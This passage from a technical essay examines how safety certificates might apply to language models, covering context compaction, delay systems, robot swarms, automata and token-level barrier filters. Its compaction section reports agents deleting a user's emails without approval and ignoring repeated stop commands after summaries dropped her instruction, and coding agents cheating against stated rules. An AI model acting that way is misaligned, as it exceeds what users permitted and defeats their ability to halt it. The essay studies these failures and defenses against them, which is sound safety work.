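These are upper limits on the error. Pakniyat derives a lower limit for a related quantity, a model's error on a task. If each new claim raises the error by at least δ on average, the expected error is at least mδ higher after m more claims. Pakniyat leaves the question of whether particular models behave this way to future work.

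A summary with a below 1 shrinks errors, but it also loses information from earlier in the conversation. Suppose two conversations differ only in whether the user gave a certain instruction. With a = 0.9, the difference between their states shrinks to at most 0.00003 of its original size after 100 steps. A summary that has to preserve the instruction cannot shrink that difference, so small errors in the same direction may add up.

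Storing the instruction as a bit avoids the dilemma. If the update rounds the stored value to 0 or 1 at every step, it removes an error of 0.001 before the next one occurs, and the two possible values stay 1 apart however long the conversation lasts.

### Written summaries as jumps

Agents that work for hours usually rely on written summaries. When the context is nearly full, the software around the model asks it to summarise the work so far, then replaces the old text with the summary. Engineers call this compaction. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI all do it, and that each later summary builds on the one before.

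The software often keeps the full transcript, but summarising it from scratch for every request would be impractical. For a transcript of 800,000 tokens and a summary of 100,000, Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that each request would cost $13 with Claude Fable 5, and that writing the summary would take about 26 minutes.

After compaction, the state is the text now in the context. It passes the update and next-tokens parts of the test, because the model computes a new cache from this text and reads nothing else from the conversation. It fails the safety part if the summary omits something that a rule depends on, just as the state fails when truncation deletes an instruction.

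An ordinary step adds one token, while compaction replaces the whole text at once, so a certificate has to treat it as a jump. Pakniyat models the arrival of a tool's output in this way, and the condition that Prajna and Jadbabaie set for jumps in hybrid systems applies here as well. Let J(s) be any summary that the model might write from the context s. The extra condition is:

if B(s) ≤ 0, then B(J(s)) ≤ 0.

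For this to be useful, B has to depend on more than the current text, because a context that has lost an instruction contains no sign of the loss. The state needs a second part, r, which lists the instructions still in force. Compaction changes the text but not r, because the user has not withdrawn anything. The designer can then define the set to be kept as the contexts that contain every instruction in r. A summary that drops any of these instructions violates the jump condition immediately, even if the agent has not yet done anything harmful.

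A case from February 2026 appears to fit this description. Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, had connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email and asked it to suggest messages to archive or delete, but to take no action until she told it to. In a post that Willison (2026) quotes, Yue explained that the setup had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, during which the agent "lost my original instruction". The agent went ahead with the clean-up and kept going after she had told it three times to stop.

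According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), Yue had to shut the agent down on the computer running it. The entry describes an attempt to delete emails, but the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that hundreds were lost. The explanation that the agent lost an instruction is Yue's own, and it does not account for why the agent ignored three new ones.

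### Experiments on lost instructions

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) re-created the situation with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. They gave the model an inbox, asked for suggestions and told it not to act without permission. Once the context exceeded 100,000 tokens, they compacted the context and sent a message such as "continue".

In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before compaction, but in 30 of them it deleted emails without approval afterwards. Only 25 of the 100 summaries kept the instruction. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 sessions, compared with 28 of the 75 in which the summary dropped the instruction.

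Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. The remaining deletions may have occurred because a summary can distort the task as well as shorten it. In one session that Wang and colleagues describe, the user had asked for suggestions, but the summary recorded the task as deleting promotional and spam emails. Checking that the instruction is present would not detect that change.

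Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested whether compaction itself causes the violations. Chen gave seven models a rule, such as a ban on emailing people outside the company, and later a request that would break it. No model broke the rule with the full text in context, but 30 per cent of responses broke it after compaction. Across all compacted contexts without special protection, the violation rate was 0 per cent when the rule had survived and 38 per cent when it had not.

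GLM-5.1 never broke the rule in a long context that Chen left uncompacted, so length alone does not explain this result. It broke the rule 60 per cent of the time when Chen removed the rule from a summary, and never when Chen put it back. The quality of the summary mattered more than the model that acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 7 per cent of cases after reading its own summaries and in 53 per cent after reading those of another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

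Rules that exist only in the context are the most vulnerable to compaction. Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for company-specific rules, but by only 6 for widely accepted ones, such as not revealing a customer's social security number. Refusals learned in training held up better, as they did under eviction.

More capable agents lose rules too. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, asked coding agents to rebuild a program from scratch, with three rules against cheating. The instructions for writing the summary explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. On average, the first summary still lacked 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth lacked 1.93 and the thirtieth lacked 2.65.

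The models differed widely. Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 left out 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex 2.73. On average, about 69 per cent of the rules survived the first summary and about 36 per cent survived ten. If every rule had the same 69 per cent chance each time, fewer than 3 per cent would have survived ten. The differences between models probably explain this gap, because a model that usually preserves rules can keep one through many summaries, while another loses it at once.

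Losing a rule does not always cause the violation that follows. Salle and colleagues found that cheating began before the first compaction in their runs, so compaction cannot have started it. They suggest that breaking a rule may sometimes cause its loss, because a model that is already breaking a rule is less likely to restate it.

Estimates of how often instructions survive also vary with the setting. In Wang and colleagues' wider tests, summaries kept only 17 per cent of instructions on average. Salle and colleagues examined 44 real coding sessions and found that 81 per cent survived. The first figure comes mostly from smaller models and from instructions that the researchers had inserted into long, often unrelated text, so the second is probably closer to ordinary use. In those real sessions, however, summaries dropped about 6 per cent of the instructions about what to build and 37 per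 cent of those about what to leave alone.

Ordinary performance scores can fail to reflect this. For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, compacting the context earlier and more often made no measurable difference to task scores. An agent can recover much of its progress by rereading its files, but a prohibition the user gave in conversation may not be recorded anywhere else.

### Keeping rules out of the summary

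A summary can be short and still preserve a rule. Tirmazi and colleagues prove that the length of the shortest adequate summary equals the one-way communication complexity. This is the length of the shortest message that lets someone who has not seen the history answer any question from a given set, within a permitted error rate. If the only question is whether the user has approved deletions, one bit is enough.

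The summaries that models write may not come close to this limit. Tirmazi and colleagues gave Anthropic's compaction service a list of 15,000 items and told it that it would later be asked only whether an item was on the list. After compaction, the answers were little better than guesses. A Bloom filter, a table of bits designed for such questions, made far fewer errors at the same size.

Rules can instead stay outside the summary. Chen's method, constraint pinning, copies each rule word for word into the context after every compaction, which uses about 47 tokens. It brought violations back to 0 per cent on all seven models and still allowed 99 per cent of legitimate requests. Wang and colleagues use a separate program to extract the user's constraints and append them to the summary, which raised retention above 90 per cent.

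Pinning a rule, like protecting its cache entries, works only if the model follows the rule. Chen recorded no violations in a larger test with 270 pinned episodes, which puts the violation rate below about 1.4 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Even at 1 per cent, at least one violation would be almost certain over 1,000 such requests. Pinning also requires a rule that someone can identify and quote, so it doesn't protect instructions that the user only implied.

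If a program can recognise the forbidden action, the guarantee need not depend on the model following the instruction. For Yue's instruction, the software could record her approval in a bit stored outside the context, which only she could change, and block every deletion until she approves. No summary could alter that bit, so the jump condition would hold whatever the model wrote.

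## How have other fields certified systems whose state is not a fixed-length vector?

Engineers have certified systems whose state is a curve, a group of any size or a word of any length. The barrier argument therefore does not need a fixed number of coordinates, which the standard theory assumes for convenience. Each field uses a different structure to keep the check finite. A transformer that reads its whole cache has none of these structures, although a token mask can supply one of them.

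### Delay systems, whose state is a stretch of the past

A driver who brakes is reacting to where the car in front was a moment ago, so the cars' present positions and speeds do not determine what happens next. The state has to include some of the past. If τ is the longest reaction delay, the state at time t is the whole curve of positions and speeds between t − τ and t. Control theorists treat the space of such curves as infinite-dimensional.

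Prajna and Jadbabaie's *Methods for Safety Verification of Time-Delay Systems* (2005) extended barrier certificates to time-delay systems. Their certificate is a functional, which is a function whose input is a curve. It must meet the usual conditions on the starting and unsafe sets, which now contain curves instead of points, and it must not increase over time.

Prajna and Jadbabaie call a curve unsafe if its newest point has just reached the edge of the unsafe region and all its earlier points lie outside. Requiring the whole curve to lie inside the region would miss a car that has just hit a wall, because the car was outside the wall until the moment of impact. A bad prefix marks the moment of violation in a text in much the same way.

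For a small example, suppose that a tank holding x litres loses liquid at x litres a minute. Half of the outflow goes down a drain, and the other half returns through a pipe after τ minutes:

dx/dt = −x(t) + 0.5 x(t − τ).

The tank must never hold more than 10 litres. Let

B = x(t) + 0.5 × (the integral of x from t − τ to t) − 8.

The integral term is the amount of liquid in the pipe, so B is the total amount of liquid minus 8. The tank's contents change at the rate −x(t) + 0.5x(t − τ). The pipe's contents change at the rate 0.5x(t) − 0.5x(t − τ), because old liquid leaves the pipe as new liquid enters. The delayed terms cancel, so B changes at the rate −0.5x(t), which is never positive. If τ is 2 minutes and the tank has held 4 litres throughout that time, B starts at 4 + 4 − 8 = 0 and cannot rise above 0. B would be above 2 if the tank held more than 10 litres, so the tank never holds that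 much.

The state here is infinite-dimensional, but checking that B never rises involves only two numbers, x(t) and x(t − τ). Prajna and Jadbabaie prove that, in general, functionals of this form can be checked with finitely many numbers. If the system has n coordinates and depends on its past at ℓ fixed delays, the conditions involve (ℓ + 1)n numbers and the disturbance, and a sum-of-squares solver can search for polynomials that meet them. They tried the method on a two-dimensional oscillator with part of the coupling between its coordinates delayed. With 2 per cent of the coupling delayed, a functional of the newest point alone was enough to prove safety for every length of delay, and the search took less than two seconds on a computer of the time. With 10 per cent delayed and the delay fixed at 1, they found a proof by adding an integral over the past to the functional.

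Proofs with an integral usually depend on how long the delay is. If liquid took 4 minutes to return to the tank, the system would contain 12 litres at the start, and its total would no longer rule out an overflow. (The level would still never exceed 4 litres, so the certificate is cautious.)

### Steering a system with a past

Kiss, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Control Barrier Functionals*, added a controller, building on the safety functionals that Orosz and Ames (2019), in *Safety Functionals for Time Delay Systems*, had defined for systems without one. As with control barrier functions, their functional H is zero or positive on the set to be kept. For every curve x_t there must be an input u that makes

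rate of change of H > −α(H),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. A suitably smooth controller that keeps the rate at or above −α(H) makes the set invariant.

In one example from Kiss and colleagues, x changes at the rate x(t)³ + x(t − 1)u. If x starts at 0.4 and the controller leaves u at zero, x becomes infinite after 3.125 units of time. They wanted to keep the root-mean-square average of x over the last unit of time below 1. The average's rate of change depends only on the value entering the window and the value leaving it, so u has no immediate effect on that rate. They therefore built a second functional from the average and its rate of change, much as Silvestre and colleagues did to steer a prompt's last token through its first. In the simulation, x sometimes exceeded 1, but the average stayed within its limit.

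No such repair is available for a functional that depends on a value at a fixed delay but not on the present one. As Kiss and colleagues put it, "the past of a system cannot be rendered safe". Similarly, a filter on a language model can choose the next token but cannot change the earlier ones.

### Why a cache is not a delay system

A key-value cache also records a stretch of the past, but one that grows with every token. The tank's certificate works because old liquid leaves the pipe as new liquid enters. An ordinary cache keeps every entry, so no term leaves a sum over its entries to offset each new one. That is how the sum over the toy cache passed its limit of 10. The model also reads every earlier entry when it processes a new token, so a condition on the values the system reads would gain variables at every step.

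The delay method would apply to a transformer only if its attention covered a fixed span of past entries, or if the influence of old entries provably faded fast enough to keep their total effect bounded. A sliding window in every layer provides a fixed span. But with such a window, each layer of Mistral 7B reads 4,096 entries, while the oscillator's behavior depends on its state at two moments.

Going from continuous time to tokens is less of a problem. Sampling a curve at regular intervals turns it into a list of fixed length, and *Certifying Safety for Nonlinear Time Delay Systems via Safety Functionals* (2021) shows that safety sets computed this way approach an infinite-dimensional safety set as the intervals shrink. Randomness is a bigger problem. Language models usually sample their tokens at random, but safety research on delay systems is limited and deals mainly with deterministic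 models in continuous time, according to *Safety Controller Synthesis for Stochastic Polynomial Time-Delayed Systems* (2026).

### Robot groups of any size

A drone in a swarm may have two neighbours at one moment and ten at the next, so a certificate for the swarm has to accept any number of neighbours.

Suppose robots move along a line, must stay at least 1 metre apart and can sense each other up to 3 metres away. In each step, a robot with a gap of g metres to its neighbour may move towards it by at most (g − 1)/2 metres. If it senses no robot on that side, it may move by at most 1 metre. Two robots that sense each other and approach as fast as the rule allows end up exactly 1 metre apart, and two that were out of range end up more than 1 metre apart. This argument applies to each pair separately, so it holds for any number of robots.

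In *GCBF+*, Zhang, So and colleagues (2024) generalise this idea to robots with complicated dynamics. Their graph control barrier function h takes the states of one robot and its neighbours within a sensing radius R. The input has M places, and unused places hold a constant. M is finite because only a limited number of robots fit inside the radius without colliding. In their two-dimensional experiments, R is 0.5 and each robot has a radius of 0.05, so comparing areas gives at most 121 robots, ignoring obstacles.

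The function has to meet two main conditions:

- At every robot, in a group of any size, the rate of change of h plus α(h) is at least zero when all the robots follow the control policy.
- A neighbour at distance R or beyond affects neither the value of h nor its slope.

The condition on distant neighbours stops h from jumping when a robot enters or leaves the sensing radius. Zhang and colleagues also require that no robots are colliding whenever h ≥ 0 at every robot. Under these conditions, they prove that a group of any size never has a collision if it starts with h ≥ 0 at every robot. They therefore need only one function, rather than a separate one for each group size. The proof for the earlier version of their method covered only one group size at a time.

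### Proved for every size, but for which function?

The theorem holds for every group size, but only if the function meets its conditions. Zhang and colleagues train a neural network to approximate such a function but do not verify that the network meets those conditions.

The network was trained on 8 robots and tested on up to 1,024. With more than 1,000 robots, over 80 per cent avoided every collision. This is impressive for a network trained on so few, but a 20 per cent collision rate would still mean about 205 of 1,024 robots colliding. The theorem allows no collisions, so at least one of its assumptions must have failed in those runs. The network may have broken the barrier condition, some robots may have started with h below zero, or the simulation's time steps may have been too coarse. On real hardware, six drones swapped places in 32 trials without a collision.

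The condition on distant neighbours also rests on observation. The network weights neighbours by softmax attention. Zhang and colleagues found that these weights approach zero near the sensing radius without any training signal to make them do so, but the theorem needs weights of exactly zero, which softmax never gives.

Later work has mostly extended the method rather than closed this gap. In *Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Safe Optimal Control*, Zhang, So and colleagues (2025) moved to discrete time, which is closer to the token-by-token steps of a language model, and supported their claims with experiments. *Deep Equivariant Multi-Agent Control Barrier Functions* (2025) again treats a swarm as safe exactly when each robot's neighbourhood is safe.

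In 2024, Zhang and colleagues thought it "difficult, if not impossible" to verify that their trained controller always keeps the system safe. Tools for checking neural barriers have improved since then. For example, *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) computes bounds through the network instead of testing points one by one. In *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, Zhou, Wu and Yang (2026) run a formal verifier on one agent and its neighbours at a time, then reuse the certificates in other systems. Their theorem matches each agent in the new system to a different agent in the verified one, so as written it covers only systems of the same size or smaller, although they present the reuse as a way to go from small systems to large ones.

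### One obstacle at a time

*Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure* (Bhave and Khound, 2026) handles a variable number of obstacles by applying one barrier function to each obstacle separately. The function's inputs describe the vehicle relative to that obstacle, including its distance and speed of approach. The paper proves that if the barrier condition holds on a set of these relative coordinates, it holds on that set for every obstacle on every map.

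The proof requires that the relative coordinates and the input together determine how fast those coordinates change. This is the continuous-time version of the update condition in the test for fixed-size states. If the coordinates omit information that affects this rate, the check must use the worst case over the missing information.

One example is an aircraft that moves in a vertical plane. If it approaches an obstacle from below, it can slow down only by cutting thrust, so it can brake no faster than gravity slows it. If it approaches from above, it can use its engines to brake. Coordinates that omit the obstacle's direction give the two situations the same state, and aircraft controlled with a barrier in those coordinates flew into obstacles.

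Bhave and Khound checked their trained barriers on samples, so their result is statistical. They also assume a single input can satisfy the constraints from all the obstacles at once. A filter that applied one barrier to each cache entry would need the same assumption, because a single next token would have to satisfy thousands of constraints.

### What a cache would need in common with a swarm

A transformer with full attention has no sensing radius, because every earlier entry gets a positive weight. The number of entries also has no limit. The swarm theorem would apply only if each token depended on a bounded number of entries and the rest had no effect at all.

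Safety would also have to be local. A swarm is safe if every neighbourhood is safe, but a conversation can break a rule through two messages far apart, such as an early one that contains a secret and a late one that repeats it.

The swarm theorem holds for any number of robots, but that number stays the same during a run. The number of agents is often fixed even in systems whose connections change. In *A Scalable Decentralized Event-Triggered Topology-Switching Protocol for Verifiable Safe Control* (Wei, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), agents leave and rejoin a communication network, but the state always includes all of them. A cache, however, gains an entry at every step. A robot joining the line during a run would have to start at least 1 metre from every other robot, and a certificate for a cache would need a similar condition for every new token.

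### Words of any length

Computer scientists face a related problem when they verify a protocol that must work for any number of machines. Regular model checking represents each machine's state as a letter from a finite alphabet and the whole system's state as a word. *On (Omega-)Regular Model Checking* (2008) describes how finite automata can represent sets of system states. A finite automaton works like the finite monitors described earlier, except that it accepts or rejects a word only at the end.

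The method requires one automaton for the starting words, another for the unsafe ones, and a finite transducer, which is an automaton that reads the current word and writes the next one. To prove that repeated steps cannot lead from a starting word to an unsafe one, an engineer looks for an invariant that an automaton can recognise. The invariant must contain every starting word and no unsafe word, and no step may lead out of it. These are the three barrier conditions, with B equal to 0 on the invariant and 1 elsewhere.

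For example, suppose machines stand in a row and only one at a time may write to a shared file. A machine with permission to write has the letter 1, and the others have 0. The leftmost machine starts with permission, so the initial word is a 1 followed by zero or more 0s. In one step, a machine can pass its permission to the right, which changes a 10 in the word to 01. A word with two or more 1s is unsafe.

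The proposed invariant is the set of words with exactly one 1. An automaton can recognise it with three states, which record whether it has read no 1s, one 1 or more than one. The automaton ends in the state "one" on every starting word and in "more" on every unsafe word. Checking the step means comparing what the automaton does with the two letters before and after they change.

| State before the two letters | State after reading 10 | State after reading 01 |
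|---|---|---|
| None | One | One |
| One | More | More |
| More | More | More |

The last two columns are the same, so the automaton reads the rest of the word from the same state in both cases and either accepts both words or rejects both. Three comparisons prove the step condition for rows of every length. The row can also grow during a run. If a new machine joins on the right with the letter 0, the automaton stays in "one" and the invariant still holds.

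A computer can do this check for any proposed automaton. *Learning to Prove Safety over Parameterised Concurrent Systems (Full Version)* (2017) explains that a finite transducer carries out the steps, so the check reduces to whether one automaton's language is contained in another's, which standard algorithms can decide.

Finding the invariant is a separate task, which Lin and Rümmer (2020) treat as a synthesis problem in *Regular Model Checking Revisited*. They note that complete solvers exist for the conditions the invariant must meet. *Finite Model Finding for Parameterized Verification* (2010) proves that whenever regular model checking can establish safety, a search for a finite countermodel can too.

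### Replacing the transducer with a neural network

Text suits this method well because it is already a word over a finite alphabet of tokens, and finite automata can recognise many sets of prompts and banned phrases. The difficulty is the step from one text to the next.

A transformer with one attention head can follow a rule that no finite transducer can follow at every length. In one example, the vocabulary is a and b, and the head attends equally to every token, with a value of 1 for a and −1 for b. The model writes a if the average is positive and b otherwise. Suppose one text has i a's and a longer one has j a's. After i b's are added to each, the shorter text is tied and the model writes b, but the longer text still has more a's than b's and the model writes a. A machine that follows the rule must therefore be in a different state after each number of a's, which requires infinitely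 many states.

Without a finite transducer, the algorithm cannot make its comparison, so using a network removes the general procedure for checking every proposed automaton. Someone may still find a proof by hand. For example, the set of texts with more a's than b's is invariant because the model adds another a each time, even though no finite automaton recognises this set.

With a maximum context, the procedure works again in principle, but translating GPT-2 small directly into a transducer would require a separate state for every possible window of tokens, which is far too many.

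Full-support sampling makes the problem much easier because any token can come next, so a tiny transducer can represent the possible steps without the neural network. As before, a ban on a phrase has no safe invariant set until a mask enforces it. If a finite-state mask removes the dangerous tokens, a finite transducer can still represent the remaining steps. For the phrase "red red blue", the four-state monitor described earlier supplies both the mask and the invariant, and an algorithm can check them for texts of every length.

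Such a proof holds whatever the model's weights are, so it does not account for any tendency the model has to avoid the phrase. A proof that relied on greedy decoding or top-p sampling to rule out the phrase would have to include the network in the transition rule again.

Delay theory replaces fixed dimension with a history of fixed duration, graph-based barrier functions replace it with a bounded neighbourhood, and regular model checking replaces it with a finite-state transition rule. Each lets engineers certify the whole state by checking a bounded piece of it. Full attention has no such piece, because a new token can depend on every earlier cache entry. A certificate for an unfiltered model would have to describe all the entries together, perhaps through their distribution.

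## Can one certificate cover the whole cache at every length?

A single function can cover caches of every length in at least two ways. It can score the text that produced the cache, or it can depend on the proportions of different entries in the cache instead of their number. Scoring the text gives a filter that has worked in small tests, but it comes without a proof that it always leaves the model a token to write. The proportions obey an equation whose invariant sets are easy to check in simple cases. These sets limit how often something happens over a long text, but they cannot rule out a single unsafe output.

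### A barrier condition on the text

Miyaoka and Inoue (2025), in *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models*, use the whole text so far as the state. Their function h gives each text a score, which is zero or positive if the text is desirable and negative if it is not. As before, sw is the text s followed by the token w. The filter allows w only if

h(sw) ≥ γh(s),

where γ is a number from 0 to 1 that the designer chooses. The filter sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1. Miyaoka and Inoue prove that no other distribution over the allowed tokens is closer to the model's own, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.

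If h(s) is at least zero, so is h(sw). By induction, the text stays desirable as long as the filter can find allowed tokens, and this argument doesn't depend on the text's length. With a score of 0.5 and γ = 0.8, for example, the next score must be at least 0.4. At γ = 0 the filter is an ordinary blocklist that stops only tokens that would immediately make the text undesirable, while at γ = 1 it stops any token that would lower the score.

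The filter also avoids the finite check that makes other certificates fail for growing caches. It tests the condition on the current text, one candidate token at a time, so nobody has to verify the condition in advance for every text. But this test does not show whether any token will be allowed later.

The guarantee is only as reliable as the score h. Miyaoka and Inoue compute h with a version of RoBERTa, a small language model, that classifies text as negative, neutral or positive; h is the positive score minus the larger of the other two. They warn that the classifier was trained on complete texts and may misjudge fragments such as "It is a". RoBERTa also accepts at most 512 tokens. For a longer text, h would have to be computed from only part of the history, which brings back the problem of truncation.

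### Keeping text positive

Miyaoka and Inoue tested the filter on Llama 3 8B with 50 openings from Reddit posts, each five tokens long. They chose openings that scored as positive but led the unfiltered model to write text that did not. The model added up to 30 tokens to each, and GPT-5-mini rated the results from 0 to 1.

| Setting | Tokens blocked per text | Naturalness | Positiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
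| No filter | 0 | 0.375 | 0.242 |
| γ = 0 (blocklist) | 368 | 0.358 | 0.368 |
| γ = 0.2 | 299 | 0.333 | 0.356 |
| γ = 0.4 | 469 | 0.364 | 0.363 |
| γ = 0.6 | 335 | 0.347 | 0.350 |
| γ = 0.8 | 575 | 0.327 | 0.385 |
| γ = 1 | 10,500 | 0.324 | 0.660 |

Every setting made the text more positive, but values of γ from 0.2 to 0.8 did little better than the blocklist. An earlier version of the work, *CBF-LLM* (Miyaoka and Inoue, 2024), suggested a clearer advantage. In that test, which generated 100 texts per setting from one opening, the blocklist blocked about 210 tokens per text, compared with 138 at γ = 0.2 and 162 at γ = 0.7. In the later test, two of the four intermediate settings blocked more tokens than the blocklist did.

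The high positiveness at γ = 1 is partly an artefact, because text can score as positive without making sense. For example, one text that began "I agree with you on" ended in a string of hashtags, including "#lovely #fun #easter".

Checking every token can also block good sentences, such as "You are clumsy, but you have high aspirations!", which looks negative halfway through. Miyaoka and Inoue therefore tried generating three tokens at a time and checking the score only after the third. With two candidates at each step, none of the resulting texts were non-positive, compared with 30 per cent for a method that picks the best candidate. With five candidates, neither method produced any non-positive texts. Checking only every third token is acceptable for tone, but would be a mistake for a rule against revealing a password.

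Senoo, Inoue and Miyaoka, from the same group, later used the filter to keep Llama 3 8B on a topic (*Topic Maintenance in Large Language Models Using Control Barrier Functions*). They report that the filter worked even with prompts meant to distract the model.

### Is there always an allowed token?

A control barrier function is valid only if every state in the set it protects has at least one input that satisfies the barrier condition. The 2024 paper quotes an invariance theorem that assumes this, and the 2025 paper quotes one that assumes the input satisfies the condition at all times. Neither paper proves that text generation meets its theorem's assumption. If the filter allows no token, the probabilities add up to zero and cannot be rescaled. The published algorithm needs 30 allowed tokens, because it searches down the list of candidates until it has found that many.

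Miyaoka and Inoue report no case in which the search failed, but at γ = 1 it rejected about 350 candidates per token. If a text scores 0.98 and every possible next token would lower the score even slightly, no token is allowed at γ = 1. At γ = 0.8, the score could fall to 0.784. This allowed drop shrinks as the score approaches zero, so the search is more likely to have no allowed token near the edge of the safe set, where the filter matters most.

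Singh and colleagues can prove that a safe input exists in their model because their controller can shift a vector in any direction by any amount. The safe inputs form a half-space (everything on one side of a flat boundary), which is never empty. A token filter has to choose from a finite list of tokens, all of which may be unsafe.

Software that makes language models write valid code faces the same problem. *ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that must write a sum of odd integers with an even total. The text "1+2" looks wrong but can still become the valid sum "1+221". The text "1+2+" is a dead end because the even number 2 can no longer change. A filter that checks only for mistakes in the text so far could reject "1+2", and one that waits for a finished program could accept "1+2+".

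*Lookahead-then-Verify* (2026) calls a constraint reliable if every intermediate output can still become a valid sentence. For a safety filter, this means that h ≥ 0 must guarantee that the text so far is harmless and can be continued safely. Nagy and colleagues point out that no algorithm can decide, for every rule, whether a safe continuation exists, even when a program can check any finished text. ChopChop therefore lets users supply approximate checks for particular rules, such as type safety in a programming language.

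A user can also create a dead end, because the filter does not control the user's messages. Suppose a hostile message lowers the score to −0.5. At γ = 0, the next token must raise the score to zero, which may be impossible. At γ = 0.8, the score only has to reach −0.4. The filter then has more tokens to choose from, but the text can stay undesirable while its score rises slowly towards zero.

### Guaranteeing a way out

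If stopping always counts as safe, the end-of-text token removes the dead ends, as it does with a token mask. If appending this token leaves h unchanged, the filter allows it whenever h(s) ≥ 0, because then h(s) ≥ γh(s). The algorithm would also have to drop its requirement of 30 allowed tokens. But stopping is not always safe. For example, an agent that has withdrawn money from one account should not stop before paying it into another.

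*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a more flexible method from control theory, the backup control barrier function. The designer starts with a small set of states in which a known controller keeps the system safe, and chooses a fallback plan for reaching it. The protected set contains every state from which the plan brings the system to the small set within a fixed time while keeping it safe on the way.

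For a language model, the fallback could be a fixed ten-token refusal followed by the end token, and the small set could be the safely finished texts. The filter would allow a token only if the model could still give the refusal afterwards with h ≥ 0 throughout. If the current text passes this test, the first token of the refusal is always allowed, because the rest of the refusal remains available. The texts that pass therefore form an invariant set at every length. The filter needs about ten extra evaluations of h for each candidate token, and it still depends on h being right.

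Other filters delete recent tokens and generate new ones. *CARE* (2025) does this when a guard model detects harm, but acknowledges that a harmful response can still get through if the method finds no safe path within its budget. *RBCBF* chooses how far to go back by estimating how risk built up over the text, then applies a barrier-based correction. Its abstract reports fewer harmful responses than with earlier rollback methods. Deleting tokens works only before they have had an effect, so an agent cannot use it to take back an email it has sent.

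Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) make the same assumption in a different form in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*. Their state is the text plus the remaining safety budget, which each token may reduce. Running out of budget carries an infinite penalty. They prove that any way of choosing tokens with a finite expected cost stays within the budget with probability 1. This is nearly true by definition, since any chance of an infinite penalty would make the expected cost infinite. The theorem leaves open whether such a way of choosing tokens exists for a given prompt. In tests, their practical method reached safety rates of 91.04 per cent on Alpaca-7B and 100 per cent on Beaver-7B-v3.

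### The cache as a set of proportions

A certificate can also use the cache directly if it ignores the number of entries, which softmax attention makes possible. Suppose a head has one-dimensional keys and values, and its cache has two entries, one with key 1 and value 4 and the other with key 0 and value 0. The query 1 gives them weights of about 0.731 and 0.269, so the output is about 2.92. If the cache holds 1,000 copies of each entry, each copy gets a thousandth of the original entry's weight, and the output is the same.

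In general, let p(k, v) be the share of cache entries with key k and value v. Leaving out the usual scaling, the output for a query q is

Σ p(k, v) exp(q · k) v / Σ p(k, v) exp(q · k),

where both sums run over the different entries. The number of entries cancels out. Blumer and colleagues use this fact to describe a cache of any length by the distribution of its entries, which they call η. The state also includes the rotary phase described earlier and, if the model has local layers, a fixed number of recent tokens.

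The next distribution depends on the cache's length t as well as on the current distribution. If half the entries in a cache are of type A, adding another A raises the share to 67 per cent in a cache of two, but only to 50.05 per cent in a cache of 1,000. The state must therefore include the length. Storing t itself would bring back a number that grows without limit, but the state can store r = 1/t instead, which stays between 0 and 1 and updates by r' = r/(1 + r).

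Treating each cache as a distribution over its entries puts caches of all lengths into one bounded state space. It also removes an obstacle to the finite check, because the set of possible distributions is compact if the entries are bounded, whereas the union of all caches is not. Finitely many sample distributions can therefore approximate every cache as closely as needed.

The number of sample points may still be impossibly large. In a one-layer model without position information, a token always has the same key and value, so the distribution is the list of token frequencies, which has 50,257 numbers for GPT-2's vocabulary. With more layers, a cache entry also depends on its context. For a model with GPT-2 small's dimensions, η would be a distribution over an 18,432-dimensional space. Describing such a distribution exactly takes infinitely many numbers, as it does for the curves in delay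 systems.

### Where the proportions go

Each new token changes the distribution by only about 1/t, so a long cache hardly changes over the next few tokens. Blumer and colleagues use this to separate generation into a fast part and a slow part.

In the one-layer model, let P be the token frequencies so far. If P stayed fixed, the next token would depend only on the current one, and generation would be an ordinary Markov chain. Let π*(P) be the long-run token frequencies of that chain. The real frequencies drift from P towards π*(P), but as they move, π*(P) moves too. Blumer and colleagues prove that over long generation, with probability 1, the frequencies follow the equation

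dP/ds = π*(P) − P.

The variable s is a slow measure of time, roughly the natural logarithm of the number of tokens. It increases by the same amount from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens as from 10,000 to 100,000.

For a transformer with many layers, the equation becomes

dη/ds = Γ(η) − η.

Here Γ(η) is the average distribution of the next cache entry when the cache is held fixed at η. The average is over all the rotary phases, after the most recent tokens have settled into their long-run pattern.

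Blumer and colleagues prove that, for each model, η converges above some temperature, although the equation alone does not guarantee this. A cache entry in one global layer depends directly only on the caches of earlier global layers, so this direct influence cannot loop back. The cache also influences itself through the tokens the model samples, but dividing the logits by a higher temperature weakens this effect. Above the threshold temperature, Γ brings any two distributions closer together by at least a fixed factor, so every starting point leads to the same limit.

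Convergence can still be slow. If Γ halves distances, the distance to the limit shrinks roughly as 1/√t, so the model must write 100 times as much text to get ten times closer.

No single temperature is high enough for all models. Blumer and colleagues show this with a three-token model that resembles rock-paper-scissors. It avoids token 1 when token 2 has been common, token 2 when token 3 has been common, and token 3 when token 1 has been common. If this avoidance is strong enough, the token frequencies never settle but circle the point where each is one third. At the strength used in the paper's illustration, the text would grow to about 22 times its length during each full circle, by my linear approximation near that point.

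Raising the temperature stops this particular model from circling. But multiplying its output weights by the same factor cancels the change exactly, so for every temperature there is a model that keeps circling.

### A set the proportions cannot leave

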